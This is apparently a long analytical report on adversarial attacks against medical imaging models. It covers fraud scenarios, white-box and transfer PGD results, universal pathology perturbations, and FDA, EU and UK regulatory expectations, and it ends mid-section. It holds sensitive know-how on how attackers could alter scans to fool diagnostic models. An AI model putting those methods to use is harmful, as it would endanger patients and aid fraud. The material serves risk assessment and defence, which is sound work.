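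For an adversarially trained network with no unusual components, improving the attack usually changes the robustness score by a few points. Larger errors are more likely when a defence blocks gradients, adds noise or includes a separate detector, and a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack may not suit such a design. The developer of a medical model with any of these features needs to test the complete system with an adaptive attack as well as AutoAttack.

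## Whether a test result describes a danger to patients

Suppose a sound PGD test reduces the pneumothorax network's accuracy to zero at a budget of two grey levels. This proves that adversarial examples exist within that budget for every X-ray in the test that the network had read correctly. The score alone does not show that someone could attack the network in a hospital, that the network will fail on noisy scans or at a new site, or that patients would come to harm.

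### Who would attack a medical model

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medicine gives attackers a financial motive and an opportunity. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and they cited an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. They expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before paying, which would let anyone who could change the algorithm's output affect the payment.

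Their scenarios involve people who handle the images as part of their work, and each attacker wants a particular kind of error.

| Attacker | Altered image | Error the attacker wants | Possible effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist who earns a fee per operation | Photograph of a harmless mole | False alarm | Unnecessary surgery |
| Company testing a cancer drug | CT scan taken after treatment | Tumour measured as too small | Treatment with an ineffective drug |
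| Insurer that must cover eye surgery if an algorithm confirms disease | Retinal photograph showing mild disease | Missed disease | No surgery |

The dermatology scenario has a precedent that did not involve AI. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

Attackers have an opportunity partly because hospitals are slow to update their systems. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a set of diagnosis codes published in 1978, although a replacement had existed since 1990. A weakness in a deployed model could last for years too. Hospitals also take images in standard positions, so an attack doesn't have to work from many angles and in different light. Many developers fine-tune one of a few public networks, which helps an attacker build a similar model and use it to design the attack. An attacker who altered only borderline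 images would be hard to catch, because experts already disagree about those images.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) points out that doctors already shape their data to suit insurers' software. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination of codes. It suggested billing for the component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure. Doctors who do this submit only true codes, but their choice of codes changes the insurer's decision. This is good evidence that doctors have a motive to influence the software, though the doctors in this example don't compute gradients to do it.

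### Simpler ways to cheat

A dermatologist who can alter a photograph of a harmless mole could instead send a photograph of someone else's melanoma, without needing a substitute model. Finlayson and colleagues reply that an insurer could detect the swap. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial change leaves those personal features intact. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues therefore expect fraudsters to start by swapping images and switch to adversarial changes once insurers check identity.

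In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) adds that doctors might hesitate to send a plainly fake image but feel comfortable rotating or rescaling a real one, or picking the most favourable of several. Finlayson counts these as adversarial attacks too, following researchers who define an attack by its intent.

The reply is plausible, but it makes PGD scores less relevant to fraud. Suppose a network wrongly flags 5 percent of photographs of harmless moles. If a dermatologist took 20 photographs of one mole and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 percent. The real chance is probably lower because photographs of the same mole are similar. This method changes no pixels, so a network with high robust accuracy at 2/255 could still be easy to cheat this way.

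An intruder who wants to disrupt a hospital has simpler options. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026) describes a phishing email that left a county's health service working with pen and paper for months. Weak security can also expose the images themselves. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. To carry out a PGD attack, however, an intruder who can read an image must also be able to replace it before the model analyses it.

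In 2019, Finlayson did not consider attacks on medical imaging very realistic yet, because he had found no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve claims. He also thought people were unlikely to use such attacks to hurt patients, and compared them to pacemaker hacks, which had been possible for more than a decade but had attracted little interest from criminals.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote the same year that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. A brief search of the web and the medical database PubMed found no documented case since then. A successful attack would be hard to notice, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened.

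### Attacks without the model's weights

The dermatologist would probably not have the weights of the insurer's model, so a white-box score overstates what this attacker could do. A transfer attack, which is computed on a substitute network, is more realistic. When Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD this way, the target model still correctly classified 0.01 percent of retinal photographs, 15.1 percent of chest X-rays and 37.9 percent of skin images, compared with none in any of the three tasks under white-box PGD.

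These conditions were very favourable to the attacker because the substitute had the same architecture as the target and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, the same training data. They tested attacks where the two networks had less in common, using two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and a budget of 2.55 grey levels. The table shows the target's AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD. "Pre-trained" networks were first trained on ImageNet photographs, while the others were trained only on medical images.

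| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained target, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained substitute, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained substitute, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Substitute not pre-trained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **Target not pre-trained, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
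| Same architecture and training data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture and patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different architecture, half as many patients, all different | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Shared pre-training made the largest difference for retinal photographs. An attacker with a pre-trained substitute of the same architecture reduced the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00, but a substitute without pre-training reduced it only to 0.80. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together. In pathology, pre-training did not improve accuracy and made these attacks less effective.

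Private training data gives some protection, but not always enough. Bortsova and colleagues also trained retinal networks on a small set of patients and attacked them using substitute networks trained on a larger set of different patients. When both networks were pre-trained and had the same architecture, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pre-training, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a network with an AUROC of 0.61 before any attack is of little use in a clinic.

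For networks without pre-training, FGSM transferred better than PGD on retinal photographs. At the same budget, the two attacks were nearly equal on the other images, with an AUROC of 0.55 under FGSM and 0.57 under PGD for chest X-rays, and 0.56 under both for pathology. At a budget of 7.65 grey levels, PGD was the stronger attack on X-rays. A tester who wants to simulate an outside attacker should therefore run both.

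Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack from outside, because the changes to the images became visible before they did much damage. But the experiment behind this conclusion used only networks without pre-training. Their pre-trained retinal networks failed completely under changes of a size the team had found almost imperceptible in retinal photographs.

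Curl and colleagues report much higher transfer rates. On average, attacks transferred from one vision transformer to another with 91.1 to 93.4 percent success, and from one convolutional network to another with 72.0 to 82.4 percent success. We can infer little about real medical models from these rates, because the networks had no medical fine-tuning and probably misread many of the images before the attack.

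They also report that an attack combining several substitutes succeeded against other networks 92.3 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for attacks using one substitute. Errors on unaltered images cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of attack had the same targets. However, the combined attack used gradients from every substitute in the same family. If these included the target, as their description indicates, it was partly a white-box attack.

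Ghamizi and colleagues attacked six chest X-ray networks, each trained on a different collection or mix of collections, and used each in turn as the substitute for generating transfer attacks. One target matched the most probable true label on 4.78 percent of X-rays under a white-box attack, but on only 2.25 to 2.53 percent under transfer attacks. A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transfer attack, so this one was probably too weak.

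The five substitutes also gave almost identical scores on each target, possibly because the networks often ranked the wrong label first even without an attack. Ghamizi and colleagues do not report how often the top-ranked label was wrong for unaltered X-rays, so the effect of the transfer attacks is uncertain.

### One pattern for many images

An ordinary PGD attack computes a separate change for each image. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of PGD to compute a single pattern that works on many images. The attack targets foundation models, large networks that convert tissue images into lists of features for other programs to use. It pushes the features of each altered image as far as possible from those of the original. During the search, it randomly hides parts of the input and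 blocks some of the network's internal connections so that the pattern does not depend too heavily on one model.

Wang and colleagues computed the pattern on a model called UNI2-h and added it to new images of bowel tissue. A simple classifier used each model's features to identify the tissue type.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h, used to compute the pattern | 97.37% | 12.27% |
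| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% |

FGSM was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 67.2 percent on UNI2-h and 70.5 percent on Virchow2. Wang and colleagues fitted changes to individual images, which reduced accuracy on those images to zero. When they applied the same changes to new images, accuracy was 95.00 percent.

The universal pattern makes an attack more practical, because the attacker needs neither the target's weights nor the patient's image in advance. Malware on a slide scanner could add the same pattern to every image. However, the budget was 20, presumably in grey levels, about eight times the 2.55 that Bortsova and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues describe the altered bowel images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but report clear visual changes in those from another collection.

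The damage was also much smaller when a model examined a whole slide. Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, which answers questions about slides, with a pattern computed on its own image-processing network. Accuracy over all the diagnostic tasks fell from 54.2 to 49.1 percent. Some tasks had larger losses. For example, accuracy in predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which can affect the choice of treatment, fell from 79.3 to 60.6 percent. Results on small pieces of tissue are therefore a poor guide to how an attack would affect a patient's diagnosis.

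### Noise, blur and compression

A model that fails under PGD may cope well with ordinary noise. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that an adversarial pattern has almost no chance of arising by accident. A control experiment by Bortsova and colleagues supports this. FGSM changes of 7.65 grey levels, computed on a substitute model, lowered the AUROC for pathology images from 0.87 to 0.33, but it stayed at 0.87 when the same changes were shuffled randomly across each image. For chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.75 on unaltered images, 0.52 under attack and 0.72 with the shuffled changes.

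A good PGD score also doesn't guarantee that a model will perform well under ordinary image variation. Brightening an X-ray by a tenth of the full scale changes pixels by about 25 grey levels, whereas an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8. Blur can change pixels near a sharp edge by even more than 25. Even a proof that a model is robust to all changes within the limit would not cover these larger ones.

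*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* compared four small networks on seven collections of medical images, using only 50 training images per class. It ranked the networks on each collection from 1 (best) to 4, with and without corruptions such as noise and blur, and averaged the ranks.

| Network | Unaltered images | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
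| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

The networks rank in the same order on corrupted images as on unaltered ones, but the attacks change that order. ABMIL ranked third under corruptions, last under FGSM and first under PGD. A hospital that chose the network that ranked first under PGD would get one of the two weakest on ordinary scans.

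On images of abdominal organs, ABMIL scored 0.065 under both attacks but moved from last place under FGSM to first under PGD, because the other three networks lost between 0.013 and 0.019. Differences this small are often within the variation between training runs. In the study, the ranks serve only as a rough comparison.

The ranking of the networks also depends on the measure used. ABMIL kept the largest share of its original performance in all three tests, with 96 percent under corruptions, 31 percent under FGSM and 30 percent under PGD. But ABMIL started with lower performance. On unaltered blood cell images, it scored 0.232, compared with 0.597 for ZACH-ViT.

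The gap between scores under ordinary corruption and under attack was much larger than the differences between networks. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, ZACH-ViT scored 0.813 on unaltered images, 0.775 on average under corruptions and 0.231 on average under PGD. Someone who saw only the PGD result would greatly overestimate how much noise or compression in an X-ray lowers the network's score.

Finlayson argues that the attacks still matter because they show that a model responds to features that should not affect the diagnosis, which makes it harder to trust in new conditions. Such a result is a good reason to investigate the model further, but it does not predict how often the model will fail on a particular type of scan. Finlayson's list of concerns about medical AI began with dataset shift, in which new data differ from the training data, and did not include adversarial attacks.

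### A new hospital or scanner

A move to another hospital may change the scanners, patients and ways of labelling disease all at once. Adding artificial noise does not reproduce these changes, and the ZACH-ViT study did not test such a move.

Robustness scores can vary greatly between image collections, as Ghamizi and colleagues found with white-box PGD at 1/255. The table gives the share of X-rays for which the network's most probable label matched the most probable true label.

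| Network's training data | NIH X-rays | CheXpert X-rays | PadChest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 34.38% | 3.31% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 11.78% | 12.06% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 5.72% | 17.47% |

Of these three networks, the one trained on NIH images looks the most robust on two collections and the least robust on the third. It did better on CheXpert images than on NIH images, although it was trained on the latter. Some of these differences may have existed before the attack, because accuracy on unaltered images also varies between collections. Still, a developer can't assume that a score measured on one hospital's images will apply at another.

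Adversarial training might help at a new hospital if it teaches a network to ignore unreliable details, or hurt if it makes the network less accurate overall. The pathology study by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues provides limited evidence on this, as it tested kidney cancer networks on patients from a second centre. On unaltered slides from that centre, adversarial training lowered the AUROC slightly for the ResNet, from 0.960 to 0.954, and somewhat more for the transformer. The 2021 study of adversarial training with dual batch normalisation also reported good results on X-rays from another institution.

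These results suggest that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy much at a new centre, but they don't show that it reduces the loss of accuracy caused by moving there. Suppose the ordinary ResNet had an AUROC of 0.98 at its original centre and the adversarially trained one had 0.96. Moving to the second centre would then have lowered the ordinary network's AUROC by 0.020 and the adversarially trained network's by only 0.006, although the ordinary network would still be slightly better there. Measuring the effect requires results for both networks at both centres.

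### Equal accuracy, different numbers of missed cancers

Even if an attack were certain to happen, robust accuracy would not measure how many patients the attack would harm. For example, two networks examining scans from the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, could each read 800 scans correctly under attack and still harm different numbers of patients.

| Result under attack | Network A | Network B |
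|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 790 of 900 | 710 of 900 |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Missed cancers | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms | 110 | 190 |

Network A misses nine times as many cancers as Network B, but B causes 80 more false alarms, which may lead to anxiety, further scans and biopsies. Most clinics would probably prefer B, even though it does not score higher on robust accuracy.

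The usual attack also causes both missed disease and false alarms in the same test, although the dermatologist and the insurer in the fraud scenarios would each want only one of these errors. A network may resist one much better than the other.

### Several diseases and uncertain labels

The harm from an error also depends on which diseases the network confuses, but ordinary accuracy counts every wrong answer equally. Ghamizi and colleagues distinguish a miss, in which the correct disease is not among the network's most probable answers, from a misinterpretation, in which the top answer leads to the wrong diagnosis. They argue that a misinterpretation is less harmful if the predicted and actual diseases need similar treatment or often occur together.

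Their RISK score is meant to account for this. It adds up the network's outputs after the attack, giving more weight to findings that rarely accompany the one the network ranked highest before the attack.

The choice of measure changed which network looked best. The table compares three of the six networks under an attack designed to produce unlikely combinations.

| Network's training data | Top-three accuracy (higher is better) | RISK (lower is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
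|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.31% | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| PadChest | 16.13% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| RSNA | 0% | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The PadChest network kept the most correct labels among its top three answers but had the worst RISK score. The RSNA network kept none, yet it looked the most robust by mean squared error, which measures how far the outputs moved. A small change in the outputs is little reassurance if the correct finding is no longer among the top three.

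RISK does not measure medical severity either. Suppose fluid around the lung often accompanies pneumothorax in the X-ray collection. An attack that makes the network report only the fluid could get a low RISK score, even though the patient might urgently need treatment for the pneumothorax. Scoring attacks by harm would require doctors to judge the consequences of each error.

Some of the supposed errors from an attack may also be matters of opinion. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made errors on 32 percent of abnormal chest X-rays. They note that one doctor may consider an X-ray adversarial while another accepts the network's answer. Suppose an attack changes the network's answer on 40 of 100 X-rays, and on 10 of those a second expert agrees with the new answer. The network is still unstable on all 40, but it has clearly misdiagnosed at most 30.

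### Whether a clinician would notice

A radiologist may correct the network's mistake before it affects the patient. In the example with 100 cancers, suppose a radiologist reads every scan and finds 80 percent of the cancers the network missed. Network A would then leave 18 cancers undetected and Network B would leave 2. If the radiologist sees only the scans the network flags, the totals remain 90 and 10.

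The radiologist might be less effective after seeing the network's answer. Ghamizi and colleagues describe a confirmation bias in radiology, in which doctors look for evidence that supports what they already think. A false "no finding" could therefore make a faint pneumothorax easier to overlook, though their experiments did not test this.

Other attacks can mislead the radiologist as well as the network. Reed Smith, a law firm, describes a study in which five radiologists tried to distinguish real mammograms from fake ones, with accuracy ranging from 29 to 71 percent. The manipulations the firm describes are more sophisticated than the small pixel changes of FGSM and PGD, and alter sensitive parts of the image, such as the cancerous region. A radiologist can still see the disease in an image changed by PGD, because the limit on pixel changes is meant to preserve it. If someone has removed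 the tumour from the image, a second reading may not help.

Harm is harder to measure when a model writes radiology reports, because an attack that rewrites most of a report without changing its findings may be harmless, while one that changes "a new nodule" to "no new nodule" could delay a cancer diagnosis. *No Evidence of Disease*, a study of attacks on models that describe chest CT scans, notes that it is still unclear what makes such an attack clinically dangerous.

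## What medical-device rules and standards say about adversarial testing

Regulators expect manufacturers of medical AI to consider deliberate attacks but let them choose the test. The European Union's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns of "model evasion", in which an attacker alters an input to deceive a model. Neither Article 15 of the Act nor the FDA's security advice for AI devices mentions FGSM or PGD or sets a minimum robust accuracy. Both treat such attacks as a security problem, which affects how a manufacturer can use a PGD result.

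### Security risks and safety risks

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The harm may come from a worn part, a confusing display or a neural network that misreads an X-ray. A security risk comes from a weakness that someone could exploit, and may result in an injured patient, a stolen record or a damaged business.

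The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends assessing safety and security risks separately. Manufacturers can often estimate from past failures how likely a part is to break, but they can't use past data to estimate how likely an attack is. A security assessment therefore considers exploitability, which is how easily an attacker could use a weakness.

Suppose a hospital X-rays 200 patients with pneumothorax a year, and the network misses 10 percent of them in ordinary use. Safety assessors can use that rate directly to estimate about 20 missed cases a year. If PGD makes the network miss all 200 in a test, they can't estimate 200 missed cases, because the test shows that the weakness exists but not how often anyone would attack. The security assessor then has to ask who could alter the images, whether that person could get the network's weights or build a good substitute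 model, and whether anyone would notice. If the attack is feasible, the missed pneumothorax goes into the safety assessment as a possible harm. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment.

In ordinary software testing, a manufacturer may decide not to fix a defect that is unlikely to matter. The FDA warns that this reasoning can fail in security testing, where an attacker can exploit the defect on purpose. The distinction matters for adversarial examples because they almost never arise by chance.

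When judging exploitability before a product goes on sale, the guidance lets manufacturers either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a milder assumption for the product's whole lifetime. White-box PGD corresponds to the first approach. A manufacturer that reports only transfer attacks is taking the second, and would need to explain why the model's weights will stay secret for as long as hospitals use the product.

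### The FDA's cybersecurity guidance

The FDA issued the current version of this guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing one from June 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, but some reflect binding legal duties. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A pneumothorax network on a connected hospital server would probably qualify. Since March 2023, companies that apply to sell such a device have had to show how they will keep it secure. The law requires a "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity but does not set a numerical score.

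The FDA recommends four groups of tests:

- tests that the device meets its security requirements,
- tests that its defences work against the threats the manufacturer has identified,
- vulnerability tests, such as feeding the software malformed data, and
- penetration tests, in which skilled testers try to break in.

"Robustness" appears in this list beside malformed and unexpected inputs, so it doesn't mean robust accuracy. The list does not include FGSM or PGD, but the second group could lead a manufacturer to use them. If its threat model includes someone who alters X-rays, the manufacturer should provide evidence that its defences work against that person, which could include a well-run PGD test.

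The FDA also suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter the data passing through it. FGSM and PGD tests usually make a similar assumption, that the attacker can edit an image just before the model reads it. If the scanner digitally signs each image, the software can reject any image altered in transit, regardless of the model's robust accuracy. The signature would not stop malware that alters the image before the scanner signs it, or a dermatologist who edits a photograph before uploading it.

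Manufacturers should also describe how their system resists attacks that could harm many patients at once. Wang and colleagues computed such an attack, a single pattern for many pathology images. An ordinary PGD test would not show whether such a pattern exists.

The FDA asks that penetration test reports describe the testers' expertise and independence, the scope and duration of the work, the methods and the findings. It also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example every year. A robustness score from before release would therefore not be enough on its own, even if the model never changed, because attack methods improve.

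### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) addresses attacks on models more directly, but it is only a draft. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. In late October, the security company Blue Goat Cyber (2026) still described the document as a draft for comment.

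The draft's cybersecurity section lists seven kinds of threat, including model evasion, data poisoning and data leakage. It mentions adversarial examples once, as a way to exploit a model's known biases. To counter evasion, the FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs follow expected patterns. It warns that adversarial training can lower accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they handle this trade-off.

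The suggested defence is reasonable, but the draft does not specify an attack to test it with. This is a serious gap because a network trained on FGSM examples can score well under FGSM yet have no robustness to PGD, so a manufacturer could follow the suggestion and still have a model that is easy to fool.

At a minimum, the FDA asks for fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds software malformed data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. An X-ray altered by PGD is well-formed. It has the right dimensions and its pixel values are in the normal range, so input checks would probably accept it, and the network processes it without an error message.

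Penetration testers could run PGD if the manufacturer asked them to attack the model itself, but they could also test only passwords and network ports. Unless the report gives the scope, readers can't tell whether a passed penetration test included adversarial examples.

The FDA is more specific about ordinary variation between hospitals. In the draft, it says that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also recommends reporting results separately for different patient groups, and suggests that manufacturers monitor devices in use for changes in patients or input data. These measures address failures at a new hospital, which a PGD score does not predict.

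Manufacturers may face questions about attacks before the draft becomes final. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* that the FDA's security questions about AI have risen sharply. It also says the FDA has recognised AAMI CR515, a 2025 document on the security of machine learning devices. Recognition lets a manufacturer cite the document in an application but does not make it compulsory.

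### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that generate text or other content. The paper does not require any testing. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. Lenz (2026) counts 26 questions for the public in the paper, on subjects such as risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (*Regulating a Moving Target*).

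According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the FDA thinks generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be practical. Even for a simple X-ray classifier, sampling fails to find the worst case, so researchers use PGD to search for it. With a generative model, the tester also has to decide which of many possible answers count as dangerous.

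The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers among other businesses, supports this approach but asks for clearer criteria. It wants the FDA to consider both unnecessary and missed referrals. An attack test could likewise report false alarms and missed disease separately.

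Comments closed on 19 October 2026. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds.

### The European Union

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Its paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples and requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them. Under the Act, the "robustness" that medical papers measure with PGD is therefore mostly evidence of cybersecurity.

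The EU AI Act does not specify which attack to use, how large the perturbation budget should be or what score is good enough. Article 13 does require the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. This could lead manufacturers to give hospitals their attack results, though they could also describe their cybersecurity in other ways.

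None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). It moved the start date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Those standards may eventually supply the test methods that the Act leaves out.

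Article 15 of the AI Act may never apply to medical devices in its present form. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's wider reform. In September 2026 the TÜV association, whose members test and certify products, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members have a commercial interest in testing requirements, but the warning matters for adversarial testing because the device regulations do not mention adversarial examples.

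For now, manufacturers have to follow those regulations. The Medical Device Regulation requires them to develop software according to the state of the art, including for risk management and information security, and to set minimum IT security measures for its use. The law leaves it to manufacturers and independent assessors to judge whether the state of the art for an image classifier includes an attack test, and they could reasonably conclude that it does.

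In 2025, two EU advisory bodies issued joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the AI Act and the device regulations apply together. It is not binding and predates the new timetable. Under the guidance, an AI device counts as high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to review it, as is usual for diagnostic software. Manufacturers can use one set of technical documents for both sets of rules, so they could report attack results alongside the clinical evidence and risk assessment.

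### The United Kingdom

NHS England treats two clinical safety standards for health IT systems as mandatory. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

The 2018 editions cover health software in general and do not prescribe tests for neural networks. A manufacturer might record "network misses a pneumothorax because someone altered the X-ray" as a hazard and cite a PGD result as evidence that it could happen. It would then have to rate the hazard's severity and likelihood, and PGD does not help estimate the likelihood.

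Two standards are useful because the risk depends partly on the hospital. The manufacturer knows how the model behaves under attack, while the hospital knows who can alter its images and whether a radiologist reads every scan. The same PGD score could therefore lead to different conclusions about risk at two hospitals.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates the devices themselves. Its main regulations, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, have no specific rule on adversarial examples. The agency has been working on AI through a reform programme that includes cybersecurity. In 2024 it also started the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators try out ways to assess AI devices. In 2021, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published ten advisory principles for machine learning devices. One is to follow good security practices, but none specifies an attack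 to test with.

### Technical standards

Most technical standards are voluntary, though regulators often accept compliance with them as evidence that a manufacturer has met a legal duty.

| Document | Subject | Use for an attack test |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019) | Risks of all medical devices | Gives a process for assessing the harm an attack could cause |
| BS/AAMI 34971 (2023) | Applying ISO 14971 to machine learning | Helps identify hazards specific to AI |
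| AAMI CR515 (2025) | Security of machine learning devices | Helps build a threat model |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Overview of robustness tests for neural networks | Helps choose a type of test |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Mathematical proofs of robustness | Can support a lower bound on accuracy |
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Attacks on machine learning and defences | Defines terms and describes PGD |

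ISO 14971 has the most influence on device makers. It covers data and system security as well as familiar hazards such as radiation and electricity. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and must show that the device meets them, so the standard contains no robustness threshold. A single threshold would make little sense because more errors are acceptable in a network that only sorts a radiologist's worklist than in one that sends patients home without a human reading their scans.

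The ISO/IEC 24029 series comes closer to addressing FGSM and PGD, but it applies to neural networks in every industry. Part 1 groups tests into statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 deals with formal methods, which produce the kind of proof behind certified accuracy. The user has to choose the range of inputs that a proof covers.

NIST's taxonomy is the only document in the table that I can be sure names PGD.

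The taxonomy describes the attack as one of several ways that an attacker with full access to a classifier's weights can evade it. It gives developers and regulators a shared vocabulary, but it is voluntary and does not set out a test for medical devices.

### What cleared devices disclose

No published survey appears to have counted how many cleared AI devices report results under FGSM, PGD or any similar attack. The FDA publishes summaries of most of the devices it authorises, and its 2025 draft guidance recommends that they include more about how each AI device works and how the manufacturer validated it. But manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and they submit their cybersecurity evidence in a separate part of the application. A manufacturer may therefore have run an attack test that doesn't appear in the public summary.

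The evidence on clinical trials is better. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and PubMed for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

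These figures measure how often researchers had studied the devices' effects on patients. They do not show that the other 1,354 devices are unsafe, or show how any of the devices would perform under attack. Some devices may have evidence that the search missed, such as trials in other registries or unpublished tests that the manufacturer sent to the FDA.

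## What a clinical safety assessment should require

An attack test supplies only part of the evidence in a manufacturer's safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers should maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the written argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, which applies AMLAS to a car that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a tool for sepsis treatment.

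FGSM and PGD fit into the verification stage, where AMLAS requires at least one check for every safety requirement. But a PGD score alone can't show that a model is robust in the AMLAS sense, which is broader than robust accuracy. A robust model in this sense still performs well when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data, for example because a sensor has failed.

### From a passed test to a safety claim

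Suppose PGD finds no adversarial example for any of 300 X-rays, and the manufacturer concludes that altered X-rays will not cause unacceptable harm. The conclusion needs five premises:

1. The attack found no adversarial example on the test images.
2. The search was strong enough to find one if it existed.
3. The perturbation budget covers the changes that matter.
4. The test images represent the clinic's patients and scanners.
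5. The clinic will catch the model's remaining errors, or patients can tolerate them.

The test establishes only that the attack found nothing, so the other four premises need their own evidence. An assessor who is 90 percent confident in each, and treats them as independent, should be only 66 percent confident that all four hold.

A single altered X-ray that the network misreads is enough to prove a weakness within the stated limit on pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues say that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. A model that passes the test may still fail under a realistic attack, because the attacker may be able to make changes that the test did not allow.

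### What 300 images can prove

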